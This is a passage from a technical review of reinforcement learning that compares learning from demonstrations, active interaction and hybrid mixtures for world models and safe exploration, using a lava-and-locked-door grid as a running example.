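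Much better results are possible if the mentor's policy is simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless. The agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. In most rounds it follows a policy drawn from this list. It asks for help occasionally at random, and also whenever it has not seen the mentor choose its intended action in a similar situation.

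This agent still makes mistakes, but only in situations close to ones where the mentor approved the same action, so each mistake carries little risk. If one number describes the situation, the bounds for a million rounds are about 100 mistakes, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, and about 100,000 questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. Together, the mistakes add a 1% chance of catastrophe to any risk from the mentor's own policy. As the number of rounds grows, both this added risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question fall towards zero.

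The bounds weaken quickly when a situation takes more numbers to describe. With ten numbers, the same calculation gives upper limits of about 720,000 questions in a million rounds and an extra risk of around 50%. The agent might do better in practice, but the bounds offer little assurance for a robot with a camera, because each image takes far more than ten numbers to describe.

Local generalisation is also a strong assumption near lava. Stepping onto floor and stepping into lava can look almost the same to an agent that gives little weight to colour, and following advice about the first would then be fatal in the second. The similarity measure must place the two far apart so that the agent recognises that the situation is new and asks for advice.

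The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must earn reward as well as stay alive, in worlds with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no restarts. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the rate at which it asks questions approaches zero. A mentor also solves the "Heaven or Hell" problem, because the agent can learn which action is better from a single answer. But the agent has to ask before it acts, and the mentor has to be available then and know which action is safe.

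## How demonstrations and interaction repair each other's gaps

An agent that asks for help needs a mentor available whenever it meets something unfamiliar, whereas a teacher who records demonstrations can leave once the recording is finished. Demonstrations also show the agent steps it would rarely discover by chance, such as using the key on the door. The agent's own attempts then supply what careful experts leave out, because when the agent runs a plan that its model overrates, it collects data where the model is wrong.

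### Trying the best plan and learning from disappointment

Abbeel and Ng (2005) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*. They were working on an autonomous helicopter and wanted to avoid methods that deliberately try everything.

1. A teacher performs the task several times, and the system records the runs and their average reward.
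2. The system fits a world model to all the runs recorded so far.
3. A planner finds the best policy in that model.
4. The agent runs the policy several times in the real world.
5. If its average reward is close enough to the teacher's, the system stops. Otherwise it adds the new runs to the data and returns to step 2.

The rewards are known in advance, so the system only has to learn the transition probabilities. No step has exploration as its purpose.

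Whenever the planner's policy does clearly worse than the teacher in reality, its runs provide new information. With enough demonstrations, the model correctly predicts how well the teacher's behaviour does. The planner could have chosen that behaviour, so the model must predict that the chosen policy does at least as well. A clearly worse result in reality therefore means the model overestimated the policy. By the simulation lemma, this can happen only if the policy visits state-action pairs that the model predicts badly, so the failed runs contain data about those pairs.

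The number of failed runs is limited because the model's estimate for each state-action pair can be wrong only so many times before it becomes accurate. The limit is simplest to count in a deterministic world, with a model that stores each pair separately. Every failed run must then include at least one pair that no earlier run contained, or the model would have predicted the whole run correctly. A world with 50 states and four actions has 200 pairs, so at most 200 runs can fail.

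For worlds with randomness, Abbeel and Ng prove a bound on the number of rounds that grows polynomially with the number of states and actions. The bound is far too loose for planning a project. With the same 50 states and four actions, runs of 20 steps and a permitted shortfall of 0.1, it is about $10^{20}$ rounds.

The agent doesn't need to explore deliberately because it only has to match the teacher. If the model underrates an untried action, the agent may never try it and so miss a better result, but it can still do what the teacher did.

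The teacher does not have to be good, either. Abbeel and Ng note that their proof only requires the initial model to be accurate for at least one good policy, so bad demonstrations can be enough if they pass through the states a good policy would visit.

### A grid with lava and a locked door

The following grid combines the two problems. The agent can move in four directions, pick up an object or use it. It starts in the bottom row on the same square as a key. The square three to the east is next to a locked door, and the goal is just behind the door. Lava covers the bottom two squares of the second column east of the start. The teacher picks up the key, walks around the lava, opens the door and reaches the goal in 11 actions.

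The chance that 11 random actions solve this task is about 1 in 121 million. After one demonstration, the model already includes what the key does, but it treats lava as floor. If it has to learn about each lava square separately, the algorithm runs as follows, with a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.98:

| Round | Plan | Value in the model | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight across, 7 actions | 0.868 | 0 |
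| 2 | One row further north, 9 actions | 0.834 | 0 |
| 3 | Around the lava, 11 actions | 0.801 | 0.801 |

The agent matches the teacher after two deaths. An agent whose model generalised from the first lava square to the second would die only once. R-MAX, which assumes that every untried action has the best possible outcome, could step into the lava from all five neighbouring positions. Abbeel and Ng's agent ignores most of these positions because they do not lead anywhere useful.

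But even one death is too many for an agent that cannot restart. The proof counts failed runs regardless of how bad each failure is, and it assumes the agent can always try again. When outcomes are random, the algorithm also runs each policy repeatedly to measure its average reward, so one bad policy can cause several accidents.

Abbeel and Ng argue that plans meant to succeed tend to be safer than plans meant to explore. Their first helicopter crash happened when a human pilot tested the machine's limits by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air. None of the dozens of policies they had tried for flying well ever deliberately jerked the helicopter around like that. This evidence is encouraging but informal, and the argument fails in the grid, where the plan that looks best leads into the lava.

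### Keeping the demonstrations in the mixture

Abbeel and Ng's proof assumes that the true dynamics are among the models the system can learn. Most practical models are too simple to fit the dynamics everywhere, so reducing their error in some places increases it in others. As the agent's own runs accumulate, the demonstrations become a smaller share of the data. If they make up only 1%, an error of 0.5 on the teacher's route adds just 0.005 to the average error. The fitting procedure may then make the model less accurate on that route to fit the agent's failures slightly better.

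Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this by taking half of each round's new transitions from an exploration distribution, such as the expert's behaviour, and half from running the current policy. The system then refits the model to all the data so far and plans again.

Their guarantee compares the best policy found in any round, $\hat\pi$, with any other policy $\pi'$. For rewards between 0 and 1, it states that

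$$V^{\pi'} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \epsilon_{\text{plan}} + C^{\pi'}\,\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the planner's error, and $\bar\epsilon$ is the model's average prediction error on the mixed data. $C^{\pi'}$ is the concentrability coefficient of $\pi'$ relative to the expert's data. If the expert is nearly optimal, $C^{\pi'}$ is close to 1 for a nearly optimal policy, and a low prediction error guarantees a good result.

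The proof depends on the equal split. Let $e_E$ be the model's average error on the expert's data and $e_\pi$ its average error on the current policy's data. Apart from the planner's error, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{C^{\pi'} e_E + e_\pi}{2}.$$

Since $C^{\pi'}$ is at least 1, the second fraction is at most $C^{\pi'}(e_E + e_\pi)/2$. The average error on a half-and-half mixture is $(e_E + e_\pi)/2$, so both errors are small when the model fits the mixture well.

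Training on only one half of the data does not limit the error on the other half. With expert data alone, $e_E$ can be zero while $e_\pi$ is large, as in the lava grid. The reverse can happen with only the agent's own data, since an agent that has never opened the door may predict its own wandering perfectly and still be wrong about the route the expert would take.

The guarantee does not ensure low prediction error. The method can fail if no available model fits the mixed data, but the designer will then see a high training error, a warning that training on a fixed set of demonstrations does not provide.

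Ross and Bagnell tested the mixture on a simulated helicopter whose state takes 21 numbers to describe. One task was to hover despite strong random forces, and some runs added a control delay that the model could not represent. Another was to circle a point with the nose facing inwards. They used three sources for the exploration half: an expert controller, the same controller with noise added to its commands, and random variations around the desired path.

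The mixed method beat training on exploration data alone in every task and with every source of exploration data. In each hovering test, training on exploration data alone worked well with only one of the three sources, and not always the same one. The mixed method eventually hovered better than the expert, whose model was inaccurate in the states that random forces pushed it into. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which uses expert data only in the first round, improved at first and then levelled off at a worse result.

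The expert must remain available, however, because it supplies new data in every round. This was easy in these tests because the expert was a program, but a human pilot would have to keep flying. The simulator also ended any hovering training run once the helicopter strayed too far from its target, but something would have to bring a real helicopter back safely.

### Hybrid learning without a world model

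In *Hybrid RL*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023) applied a similar mixture to value functions. A value function $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. An agent with an accurate $Q$ can choose the action with the highest value without predicting the next state or searching through plans.

Their algorithm, Hy-Q, starts with a fixed set of recorded transitions. In each round the agent acts on its current $Q$, adds what happens to its data, and refits $Q$ to the recorded and new data together. For a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, the refit moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

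$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The average difference that remains is the *Bellman error*. Like Ross and Bagnell, Song and colleagues keep recorded data as a substantial share of every update so that the agent's newer experience does not overwhelm it.

The argument here resembles Abbeel and Ng's. If the Bellman error is small on both the recorded data and the states the current policy visits, that policy is at least as good as any policy the recordings cover. If the error is large on the states the policy visits, its runs must differ from the earlier data, so the agent learns something from them. The agent again needs no exploration bonus.

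"Cover" has a specific meaning here. Let $b_f(s,a)$ be the Bellman error of a candidate value function $f$, $\nu_h$ the distribution of recorded data at step $h$, and $d_h^\pi$ the distribution that policy $\pi$ would produce. The *transfer coefficient* of $\pi$ is

$$C_\pi = \max_f \frac{\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{d_h^\pi}[b_f(s,a)]}{\sqrt{\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\nu_h}[b_f(s,a)^2]}},$$

or zero if this is negative. It measures how large an error could be along $\pi$'s route while remaining small in the recordings. Song and colleagues require it to be finite for some good policy, and the amount of data needed grows with its square. This is a weaker requirement than a finite concentrability coefficient. If the candidate functions generalise reliably from recorded pairs to a missing one, $C_\pi$ can be finite even though that pair never appears. The theorem also makes technical assumptions about the environment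 and the set of candidate functions.

In a small example from the paper, an agent in state A can go to B, where every action earns 1, or to C, where one of two actions earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The recordings cover only A and B. The agent knows that one of the actions in C earns 1, but not which, so going to C looks as good as going to B. An offline learner may go to C and choose the wrong action every time, whereas an agent that can interact needs only one visit to learn which action is right.

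Song and colleagues first tested Hy-Q on a combination lock with 100 steps and 10 actions per step. A single wrong action ruins the attempt, so a random agent has a $10^{-100}$ chance of finishing. One set of recordings contained mostly correct actions, and the other paired states from successful runs with random actions. Behaviour cloning failed on both, and CQL, a pessimistic offline method, solved the lock only with the first. Hy-Q solved it with both, using 500,000 recorded transitions and at most 25 million new ones. The best existing online method needed 5 to 10 times as much data.

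The result with random actions isolates one benefit of recordings. They included examples from step 80, which a random agent would almost never reach, though they did not indicate which action to take there.

The researchers also tested Hy-Q on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where random exploration fails because of a long series of traps. Their recordings came from a trained policy that scored about 6,400 points, mixed in some cases with random play. Cloning did reasonably well when at least 80% of the data came from the trained policy, but when half was random, only Hy-Q did well. With 100,000 recorded transitions, Hy-Q needed less than a tenth of the interaction that RND, an online method that rewards novelty, needed. But the researchers had also used RND to train the policy that made the recordings, and the comparison leaves out the interaction used for that training.

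These results concern value functions, so they do not show that a world model trained on the same mixture would be accurate. For world models, Chen and colleagues give more direct experimental evidence that adding interaction or exploration data helps offline agents.

### When mixing truly saves data

A method that combines demonstrations and interaction can work well and still need at least as much data as the better source alone. *Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) studies this for an agent with access to a reference policy, such as an expert's. In each episode the agent can follow the reference policy or try something else. The aim is to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best in as few episodes as possible.

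With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, an agent that only explores needs on the order of $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes. An agent that only follows the reference policy and then applies a pessimistic offline method needs on the order of $H^3SC^*/\epsilon^2$ for small enough $\epsilon$, where $C^*$ is the concentrability coefficient of the best policy. Xie and colleagues prove that in the worst case every method, including any mixture, needs at least on the order of

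$$\frac{H^3 S \min\{C^*, A\}}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes. Apart from constants and logarithms, mixing therefore cannot improve on the better of the two pure methods.

The hard cases in the proof are collections of separate choices. For example, if each state has 20 actions and the reference policy picks evenly among five of them, including the best one, knowing this policy lets the agent rule out the other 15. That reduces the data needed by a factor of four. The agent still has to test the remaining five, but following the reference policy already does that, so clever exploration doesn't help.

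This limit assumes that the reference policy covers everything the best policy does. When the reference policy covers only the beginning of the task, combining its data with exploration can help a great deal. Xie and colleagues' hybrid algorithm follows the reference policy up to a certain step and explores from there, then learns the earlier steps from the reference policy's data.

The next table applies their formulas to a task with 100 steps and 20 actions. Its values are in units of $H^3S/\epsilon^2$ episodes and ignore constants and logarithms. In the last column, the agent acts at random after step 90 if it uses only the reference policy.

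| Method | Policy covers all 100 steps, $C^* = 5$ | Policy covers the first 90 steps, coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy only | 5 | About $10^{13}$ |
| Exploration only | 20 | 20 |
| Mixture | At least 5 | 1.9 |

The last column shows a more than tenfold reduction, but the theorem guarantees this only when the agent must come within about 0.00001 of the best policy's total reward, which could be as high as 100.

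*Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) starts from a fixed set of recordings that may have gaps anywhere in the task. Its method learns a world model by estimating transition probabilities, but only for worlds small enough to store as a table. The agent runs one policy that imitates the recordings and another that visits what they miss. A pessimistic offline method then learns from all the data.

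Let $\sigma$ be the share of the best policy's steps that the recordings may leave uncovered, and let $C^*(\sigma)$ be the concentrability coefficient for the rest. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the method needs

$$K_{\text{total}} \ge \frac{H^3 S\, C^*(\sigma)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad K_{\text{online}} \ge \frac{H^3 S A \min\{H\sigma, 1\}}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes. Recordings count towards the total, so they can replace new interaction even when they don't reduce the overall amount of data. If the best policy takes one uncovered step in every ten runs of 100 steps, $H\sigma$ is 0.1, and the online requirement is a tenth of what pure exploration needs. This doesn't contradict the result by Xie and colleagues, because their worst cases have no small gap for exploration to fill.

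The formula is less helpful when the recordings never show a necessary action. If every successful run must use the key and no recording does, $H\sigma$ is at least 1 and the formula no longer guarantees an online saving. The proof also requires a minimum number of online episodes that grows as $H^{18}S^{14}A^{14}$. Even with 10 steps, 10 states and four actions, that is more than $10^{40}$ episodes. The theorem shows that mixing can save data in principle, but it can't be used to predict the saving in any real experiment.

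*Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Breaks Sample Size Barriers in Linear MDPs* (Tan, Fan and Wei, 2024) extends such gains to larger worlds whose transitions and rewards are linear functions of known features. The paper presents two algorithms. One starts an online learner with estimates from the recordings and tries to earn reward while it explores. The other explores first, without regard to reward, and then learns a single fixed policy offline. Tan and colleagues suggest that the fixed policy is better suited to fields such as medicine, where a guarantee that holds only on average over several policies may be unacceptable. However, the second algorithm's objective does not steer the agent away from lava while it explores.

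Some systems keep only a trained value function and discard the recordings. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, prove that in the worst case, the agent may still need as many online episodes as one that starts from nothing to find a policy more accurate than the values it was given. This is true even if every value is close to correct.

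They do prove a saving when each value is either exactly right or wrong by at least some fixed amount $\beta$. This could happen if training produces accurate values where the recordings provide good coverage and large errors elsewhere. A value table for the lava grid could meet this condition, with correct values beyond the lava and a large error at the step into it. A neural network's estimates are usually at least slightly wrong everywhere, so they would meet it only approximately.

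## How much interaction is needed: experimental results

Some bounds in the previous section exceed $10^{40}$ episodes, so a designer can't use them to estimate how much an agent must act for itself in practice. Experiments give more usable numbers. The broadest set comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained DreamerV3 on 31 simulated tasks: 18 involving balance, walking, reaching and similar movements, eight with a robot arm, and five small arcade games.

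### Three agents, one set of data

For each task, an *active* agent started from scratch and gathered its own data over a million steps. Two other agents then learned offline from that data. The *passive* agent had all the data from the start and sampled from it at random. The *tandem* agent trained on exactly the same batches as the active agent, in the same order, and differed only in the random starting weights of its networks.

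In many tasks, the tandem agent did clearly worse than the active one, which suggests that the data alone did not determine the result. The passive agent also did clearly worse, though it sometimes learned faster at first because it could train on high-scoring runs that the active agent achieved only late in training.

In one maze task, a ball must travel from the top left corner to the bottom right, and only the active agent learned to get it there. The researchers counted how often the stored data included each place on each agent's final route. The median count was 650 for the active agent's route, 54.5 for the passive agent's and 37 for the tandem agent's. The passive and tandem agents, both trained offline, went wrong by straying into places that appeared less often in their training data, although that data contained many successful runs. At one point the passive agent's model produced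 an image of the ball near the goal when the ball was far away.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of self-correction. An offline agent with different starting weights finds different errors in its model to exploit, and the active agent's data do not correct them. In the seven tasks they checked, the offline agents generally predicted high rewards for runs that earned little.

The researchers also tested whether a better world model would remove the shortfall by giving tandem agents an exact copy of the active agent's model at every training step. This removed nearly all of the shortfall in a hopping task but left a large gap in a task with a four-legged robot. The active agent's data correct the model in the states its own policy visits, but a different policy can still reach states where the model is wrong. Passive agents that used the active agent's finished model, with no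 further updates, showed no similar benefit.

### Why "expert" data did worse

Chen and colleagues then split the active agent's data in half. They called the first half "suboptimal" and the second half "expert", because by then the agent was usually scoring well. A third set was a random sample from the whole run. Passive agents did worst with the expert half, and their models' prediction errors on the agents' own test runs grew during training. They did better with the random sample, even though it contained fewer good runs than the expert half. All three sets were the same size, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

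The maze was a partial exception. The active agent had solved it by the halfway point, so the second half of its runs mostly repeated the same route. Adding some of those runs reduced the variety of the data, and late in training the mixed sample did worse than the first half alone.

These "experts" were learning agents that still varied their actions, not people or finished programs, so their recordings probably contain more mistakes than a careful human's would. Real demonstrations could be even narrower, though the experiment did not test that. The experiment also used an agent with no penalty for unfamiliar actions, so we can conclude little from it about pessimistic methods.

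*Stress-Testing Offline Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning* supports the same conclusion. With plenty of high-quality data, methods without a world model did very well. Planning with a learned model did better when the data set was small, when layouts varied, or when the agent had to combine parts of mediocre runs.

### When exploration data help and when they hurt

One remedy is to collect the training data with an agent that explores. Chen and colleagues used Plan2Explore, which rewards actions whose outcomes a group of networks predict differently. Passive agents trained on this data generally beat the active agents that had collected it, and in some tasks they matched an agent that had learned the task online.

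Agents trained only on exploration data scored much lower than agents trained on task-oriented data in two harder tasks: making a four-legged robot run using camera images, and making an arm pick up and place an object. The exploration data covered many situations, but few were relevant to the task. In a reaching task with very rare rewards, the passive agent also did much worse than the active one, probably because it found few useful examples among the irrelevant ones.

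A mixture worked better in these cases. The data-collecting agent received

$$r = w_{\text{task}}\, r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{expl}}\, r_{\text{disagreement}},$$

with the two weights adding up to 1. Of the values the researchers tried, the best exploration weight was 0.5 for the running robot and 0.9 for both the maze and the pick-and-place task. A small weight on the task was apparently enough to keep the arm near the object. The weights are not shares of the data, however. They multiply rewards on different scales, so a designer would have to tune them again for a new task.

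### A few per cent of the agent's own data

The other remedy is to let the passive agent act occasionally. In one version it collected 2,000 steps at regular intervals and added them to its data. When these steps amounted to 10% of the original data, the agent generally performed as well as the active agent. At 1%, scores in some tasks swung widely, and a few agents did worse than with no new data. Chen and colleagues suggest that such rare additions briefly helped before the model overfitted to the old data again, and that a few unfamiliar runs may have acted mostly as noise.

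The amount an agent needs varies, so they also tried an adaptive rule. Every 5,000 steps the agent performs four test episodes, and the system calculates

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{model error on the test episodes}}{\text{model error on the stored data}}.$$

If the ratio exceeds 1.35, the agent collects another 2,000 steps. This matched the results of the regular 10% schedule while adding only 5.67% on average. The amount ranged from nothing to 20.3%, and it could differ greatly for the same task depending on what the agent sensed:

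| Task | Data added, position and joint readings | Data added, camera images |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| Four-legged running | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Two-legged walking | 18.3% | 7.9% |
| Humanoid walking | 17.8% | 3.6% |
| Reaching, hard version | 2.3% | 20.3% |

The 5.67% excludes the test episodes, which are also interaction. A million steps with a check every 5,000 means 800 test episodes. If each lasts 500 steps, as in the maze, that is 400,000 steps, several times the number the rule adds to the data. Checking less often would reduce this number, but for a physical robot, a crash during a test does as much damage as one during data collection.

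The rule can also miss failures that end quickly. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the rule added no data. A collision sends the player straight back to the start, where the model is accurate, so the average error stays low. One passive agent scored poorly in this game although its model error looked normal. The rule could miss a fatal step into lava in the same way, because the step would be one bad prediction at the end of an otherwise familiar run.

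The same 5.67% of new interaction might not repair a set of expert demonstrations, because the passive agents started with the active agent's entire history, including its early failures. The researchers did not add new interaction to the expert half alone. The right amount also depends on the type of model. Pinductor had only three online episodes, but it was correcting short programs, not a neural network.

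### Fifty recordings of a new task

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, compared sources of data for a model that already had broad experience. They use "hallucination" for a predicted video that looks plausible but differs from what would really happen, and argue that poor data coverage is the main cause. They trained their 350-million-parameter model, which follows the design of Dreamer 4, on recordings of varying quality from 200 simulated tasks.

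They then trained it further on 50 recordings of each of ten new tasks and used it for planning. Scores run from 0 to 1, and an agent that acts at random gets 0.118.

| New recordings | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| An agent that does nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Exploration directed at likely errors | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

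For the exploration row, the agent simulated several courses of action, carried out the one where the model seemed most likely to be wrong, and recorded the result. This provided most of the benefit of expert data without an expert. The planner performed worse with random recordings than with no new recordings, even though the random recordings made the predicted videos much more accurate.

Expert data did well here, which appears to conflict with Chen and colleagues' result. The two experiments used expert data differently. Hansen and Wang's model had already learned from 200 tasks, so the expert recordings added to a broad collection instead of replacing it. Hansen and Wang also note that their planning test mostly measures accuracy near successful behaviour, which is what an expert records. The scores come from only three episodes per task, so the gap between 0.325 and 0.362 may not be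 reliable. The combined set presumably did best partly because it contained more recordings.

The exploration method relies on estimating where the model is likely to be wrong. Hansen and Wang compute one signal of this by converting a predicted state into an image, converting the image back into a state, and measuring the difference between the two states. The states tend to differ when the model's prediction is unlike its training data. On 9,000 test sequences from the training tasks, this signal and two others each had a correlation of about 0.8 in magnitude with the actual error of the predicted video.

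Such signals don't always reveal danger. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a driving model whose internal states indicated obstacles fairly well when they came from real observations (AUROC 0.85), but less well after 15 imagined steps (0.71). Disagreement between the model's networks was little better than guessing as a sign of obstacles (0.52). An agent that collected data only where its networks disagreed could therefore miss the data it needed to fix this problem.

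### Trying other actions along the expert's route

Interaction can also start from the expert's own states, so the agent doesn't have to find them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* with language agents, which are language models that act by issuing text commands. At each state in an expert's recording, the agent proposes several actions other than the expert's. The system executes each one and, without needing a reward, records what follows, such as an error message after the agent enters an invalid date on a booking site.

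The researchers used the outcomes in two ways. In the first, the language model learned to predict the next state after each action and then trained on the expert's choices. In the second, it compared the outcomes, explained in writing why the expert's action was better, and trained on both the explanation and that action. The table gives success rates for an 8-billion-parameter model on five of the eight benchmarks.

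| Benchmark | Imitation only | Predicting outcomes | Explaining outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in text (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Other websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The model did better when it learned from the real outcomes of actions. When it wrote explanations of the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its success rate on WebShop fell to 25.0%. When it learned only to prefer the expert's action to the alternatives, without using their outcomes, it reached 53.1%. This improvement was about half as large as the one from predicting outcomes, but the training soon became unstable, and 53.1% was its peak.

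The extra experience also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. On WebShop, an eighth of the demonstrations plus the agent's own trials beat imitation with the full set, and on ALFWorld half the demonstrations were enough. This saves human work but doesn't reduce interaction, because the trials can produce up to ten times as much data as the demonstrations. Training the agent to predict outcomes generally worked better with more alternative actions per state, whereas training it on explanations worked best with about two to four.

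In the lava grid, this method would find the hazard quickly. The expert acts in eight states before reaching the goal, and each has three other possible moves, so trying each once takes 24 trials. Only one is fatal, the step south from the square just above the lava. After that trial, an agent whose model treats all lava alike would avoid the shortcut. An agent using a table of counts would not, because the shortcut enters the other lava square from a place the expert never visited. The method also depends on the agent trying the fatal step. Zhang and colleagues' agents try actions that their initial policy proposes, and a policy that has learned to avoid lava may never propose stepping into it.

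The trials also require returning the environment to each expert state. A simulator or a test website can do this, but a robot that drops a cup cannot undo the drop. CureWM's altered demonstrations have the same limitation on a physical robot, where someone must reset the scene after every attempt.

### Learning from an expert that always fails

Even an expert that fails at a task can make exploration much easier. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a simulated frozen lake. The agent must cross a 36 by 36 grid in which about a third of the squares are holes that end the episode. Walls with alternating gaps force it along a route of 123 squares with 25 turns. On 30% of steps, the ice turns the agent's intended acceleration by 90 degrees. The agent receives a reward only at the goal.

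The expert plans the shortest path on a map and tries to follow it. This path passes close to the holes and the plan ignores slipping, so the expert never reaches the goal. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, never gets away from the start when it learns alone.

In the new method, expert and learner take turns within each episode. At the start of every block of steps, a random draw decides which of them will control the whole block. The learner imitates the expert during the expert's blocks and uses ordinary reinforcement learning during its own. The system also adjusts the expert's share of the blocks, denoted by $\lambda$. It estimates how much better or worse than average each block turned out, and raises $\lambda$ only if

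$$\text{average expert result} - \text{average learner result} > \text{price of using the expert}.$$

Without a penalty for using the expert, an expert that was only as good as the learner could keep its share of control indefinitely. When the researchers removed the penalty, the expert still had some control at the end of training in 13 of 25 movement tasks.

After 20 million steps on the lake, the learner acting alone reached the goal in 98.5% of episodes. The success rate was 0% for copying the expert first and then training with PPO, and 3.7% and 27.6% for two earlier guidance methods. The expert's attempts brought the learner far enough along the route that it could find the goal, and it then learned from reward to avoid the holes.

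The same paper includes small grid worlds with locked doors and lava. These scores are averages over five training runs, with a maximum of about 1. The guided learner acts without its expert.

| Task | Expert | PPO alone | Copy, then PPO | Guided learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 16 by 16 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Key in a corridor of rooms, largest version | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
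| Crossing lava | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Guidance helped most where the agent had to discover how to use a key. In the lava task, the guided agent beat both PPO and its own expert, but copying the expert first worked better. The best score on that task, 0.64, came from a version that reduced the expert's share on a fixed schedule.

These agents learn policies, not world models, so their success doesn't show that a model trained on the same experience would predict holes or keys correctly. The method also needs an expert that can act during training, so a set of recordings isn't enough. Nor is it a safe way to learn. Twenty million steps on the lake amount to at least 28,000 episodes, and Affinita and colleagues do not report how many ended in a hole.

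### Diamonds from recordings alone

Dreamer 4 is the strongest case against the need for interaction, because it improved on imitation without acting in the game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that the agent obtained diamonds in Minecraft after training only on recordings of people playing. It succeeded in just 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes, but a policy cloned from the same recordings, using the same world model's internal features, found no diamonds. Training on imagined runs also raised the share of episodes in which the agent made an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%.

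The recordings were much broader than a set of expert solutions. Paid contractors played for 2,541 hours, equivalent to more than 7,000 of the 20-minute games in which an experienced player finds a diamond. Two of the five groups of recordings contained long periods of free play. The paper does not report how often the players died or failed. Given so many hours in a game with monsters and lava, the recordings almost certainly include some deaths, but it is impossible to tell how much those deaths contributed.

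The researchers drew half of the training sequences at random from all the recordings and half from moments when a player completed one of 20 tasks, such as mining iron. The policy learned to imitate only the successful half, while the part of the model that predicts what happens next learned only from the random half, "to avoid optimistic generations".

During training on imagined runs, the policy was also penalised for departing from a cloned version of the players' behaviour, which acts as a form of pessimism about actions that people seldom took. Chen and colleagues' passive agents had no such constraint, so the two results are compatible. Dreamer 4 also received the list of intermediate tasks in order, from collecting logs to using an iron pickaxe, so it did not have to discover the sequence itself.

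In a separate test of whether the model responds to actions, a person tried to complete 16 small tasks inside the model's predicted video, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and succeeded in 14. The person completed only five in an earlier model called Oasis. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis often filled in a large structure that nobody had built, because it was predicting what players usually do next regardless of what this player had done.

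Dreamer 4 could learn a great deal from video without recorded actions. When the researchers supplied actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model kept most of its ability to predict what actions would do. It could also apply actions learned in the game's ordinary landscape to the Nether, a region full of lava that it had seen only in videos without actions. But it did poorly there if it had seen no videos of the region. Recordings of accidents might therefore be useful even when nobody recorded the controls, though the researchers did not test this.

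These results do not measure safety. The paper does not break down the 993 episodes without a diamond, so it does not show how many ended because the agent misjudged a danger.

### When the planner is at fault

More data may not help if the agent uses its model badly. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners that look several steps ahead, carry out only the first few, and then plan again. Many of these planners score a plan by its last predicted state, even though the agent replans before reaching it.

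Suppose a planner looks ahead ten steps and executes five. A plan in which the agent wanders for five steps and then heads for the goal can get a perfect score. After those five wasted steps, the planner may choose a similar plan again and again, so that the agent never arrives even if every prediction is correct. Scoring the state at the end of the executed steps fixed this failure in two standard tasks, one of which was pushing a block into place. Scoring every state along the way fixed much of it in a wider set of tasks.

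In another task, the agent had to reach a distant door, and simple measures of distance to the goal were misleading. The best planner that used a single score succeeded in 26.5% of cases. When the system chose intermediate points and used a separate controller to reach them, success rose to 78.8–92.7%. A method that looked up the nearest recorded example also did well, so the data evidently contained much of what the agent needed.

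Low prediction error does not reliably indicate a good planner either. *VPFlow* (2026) compared a model trained to predict future states with one trained to predict how valuable those states would be. In some tests, the state-predicting model had lower prediction error but produced worse plans. In a task with a cube, it learned an internal description so simple that predicting it was trivial, and the agent never reached the goal. A rule that requests new data only when prediction error is high would not request any for such a model.

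The data and the planning method can also both contribute to failure. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how planners that improve a plan by small adjustments can drift into states absent from the training data. They can also get stuck on a poor plan because no small change improves its predicted result. The paper's remedies include adding new trajectories to the training data.

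A designer can often tell whether the model or the planner's scoring rule caused a plan to fail by running the plan in a simulator and comparing the result with the model's prediction. If the model predicted that the agent would cross the lava but the agent died, the model is wrong, and a better scoring rule will not fix it. If the model correctly predicted that the agent would wander for five steps, another thousand demonstrations are unlikely to help until the scoring rule changes.
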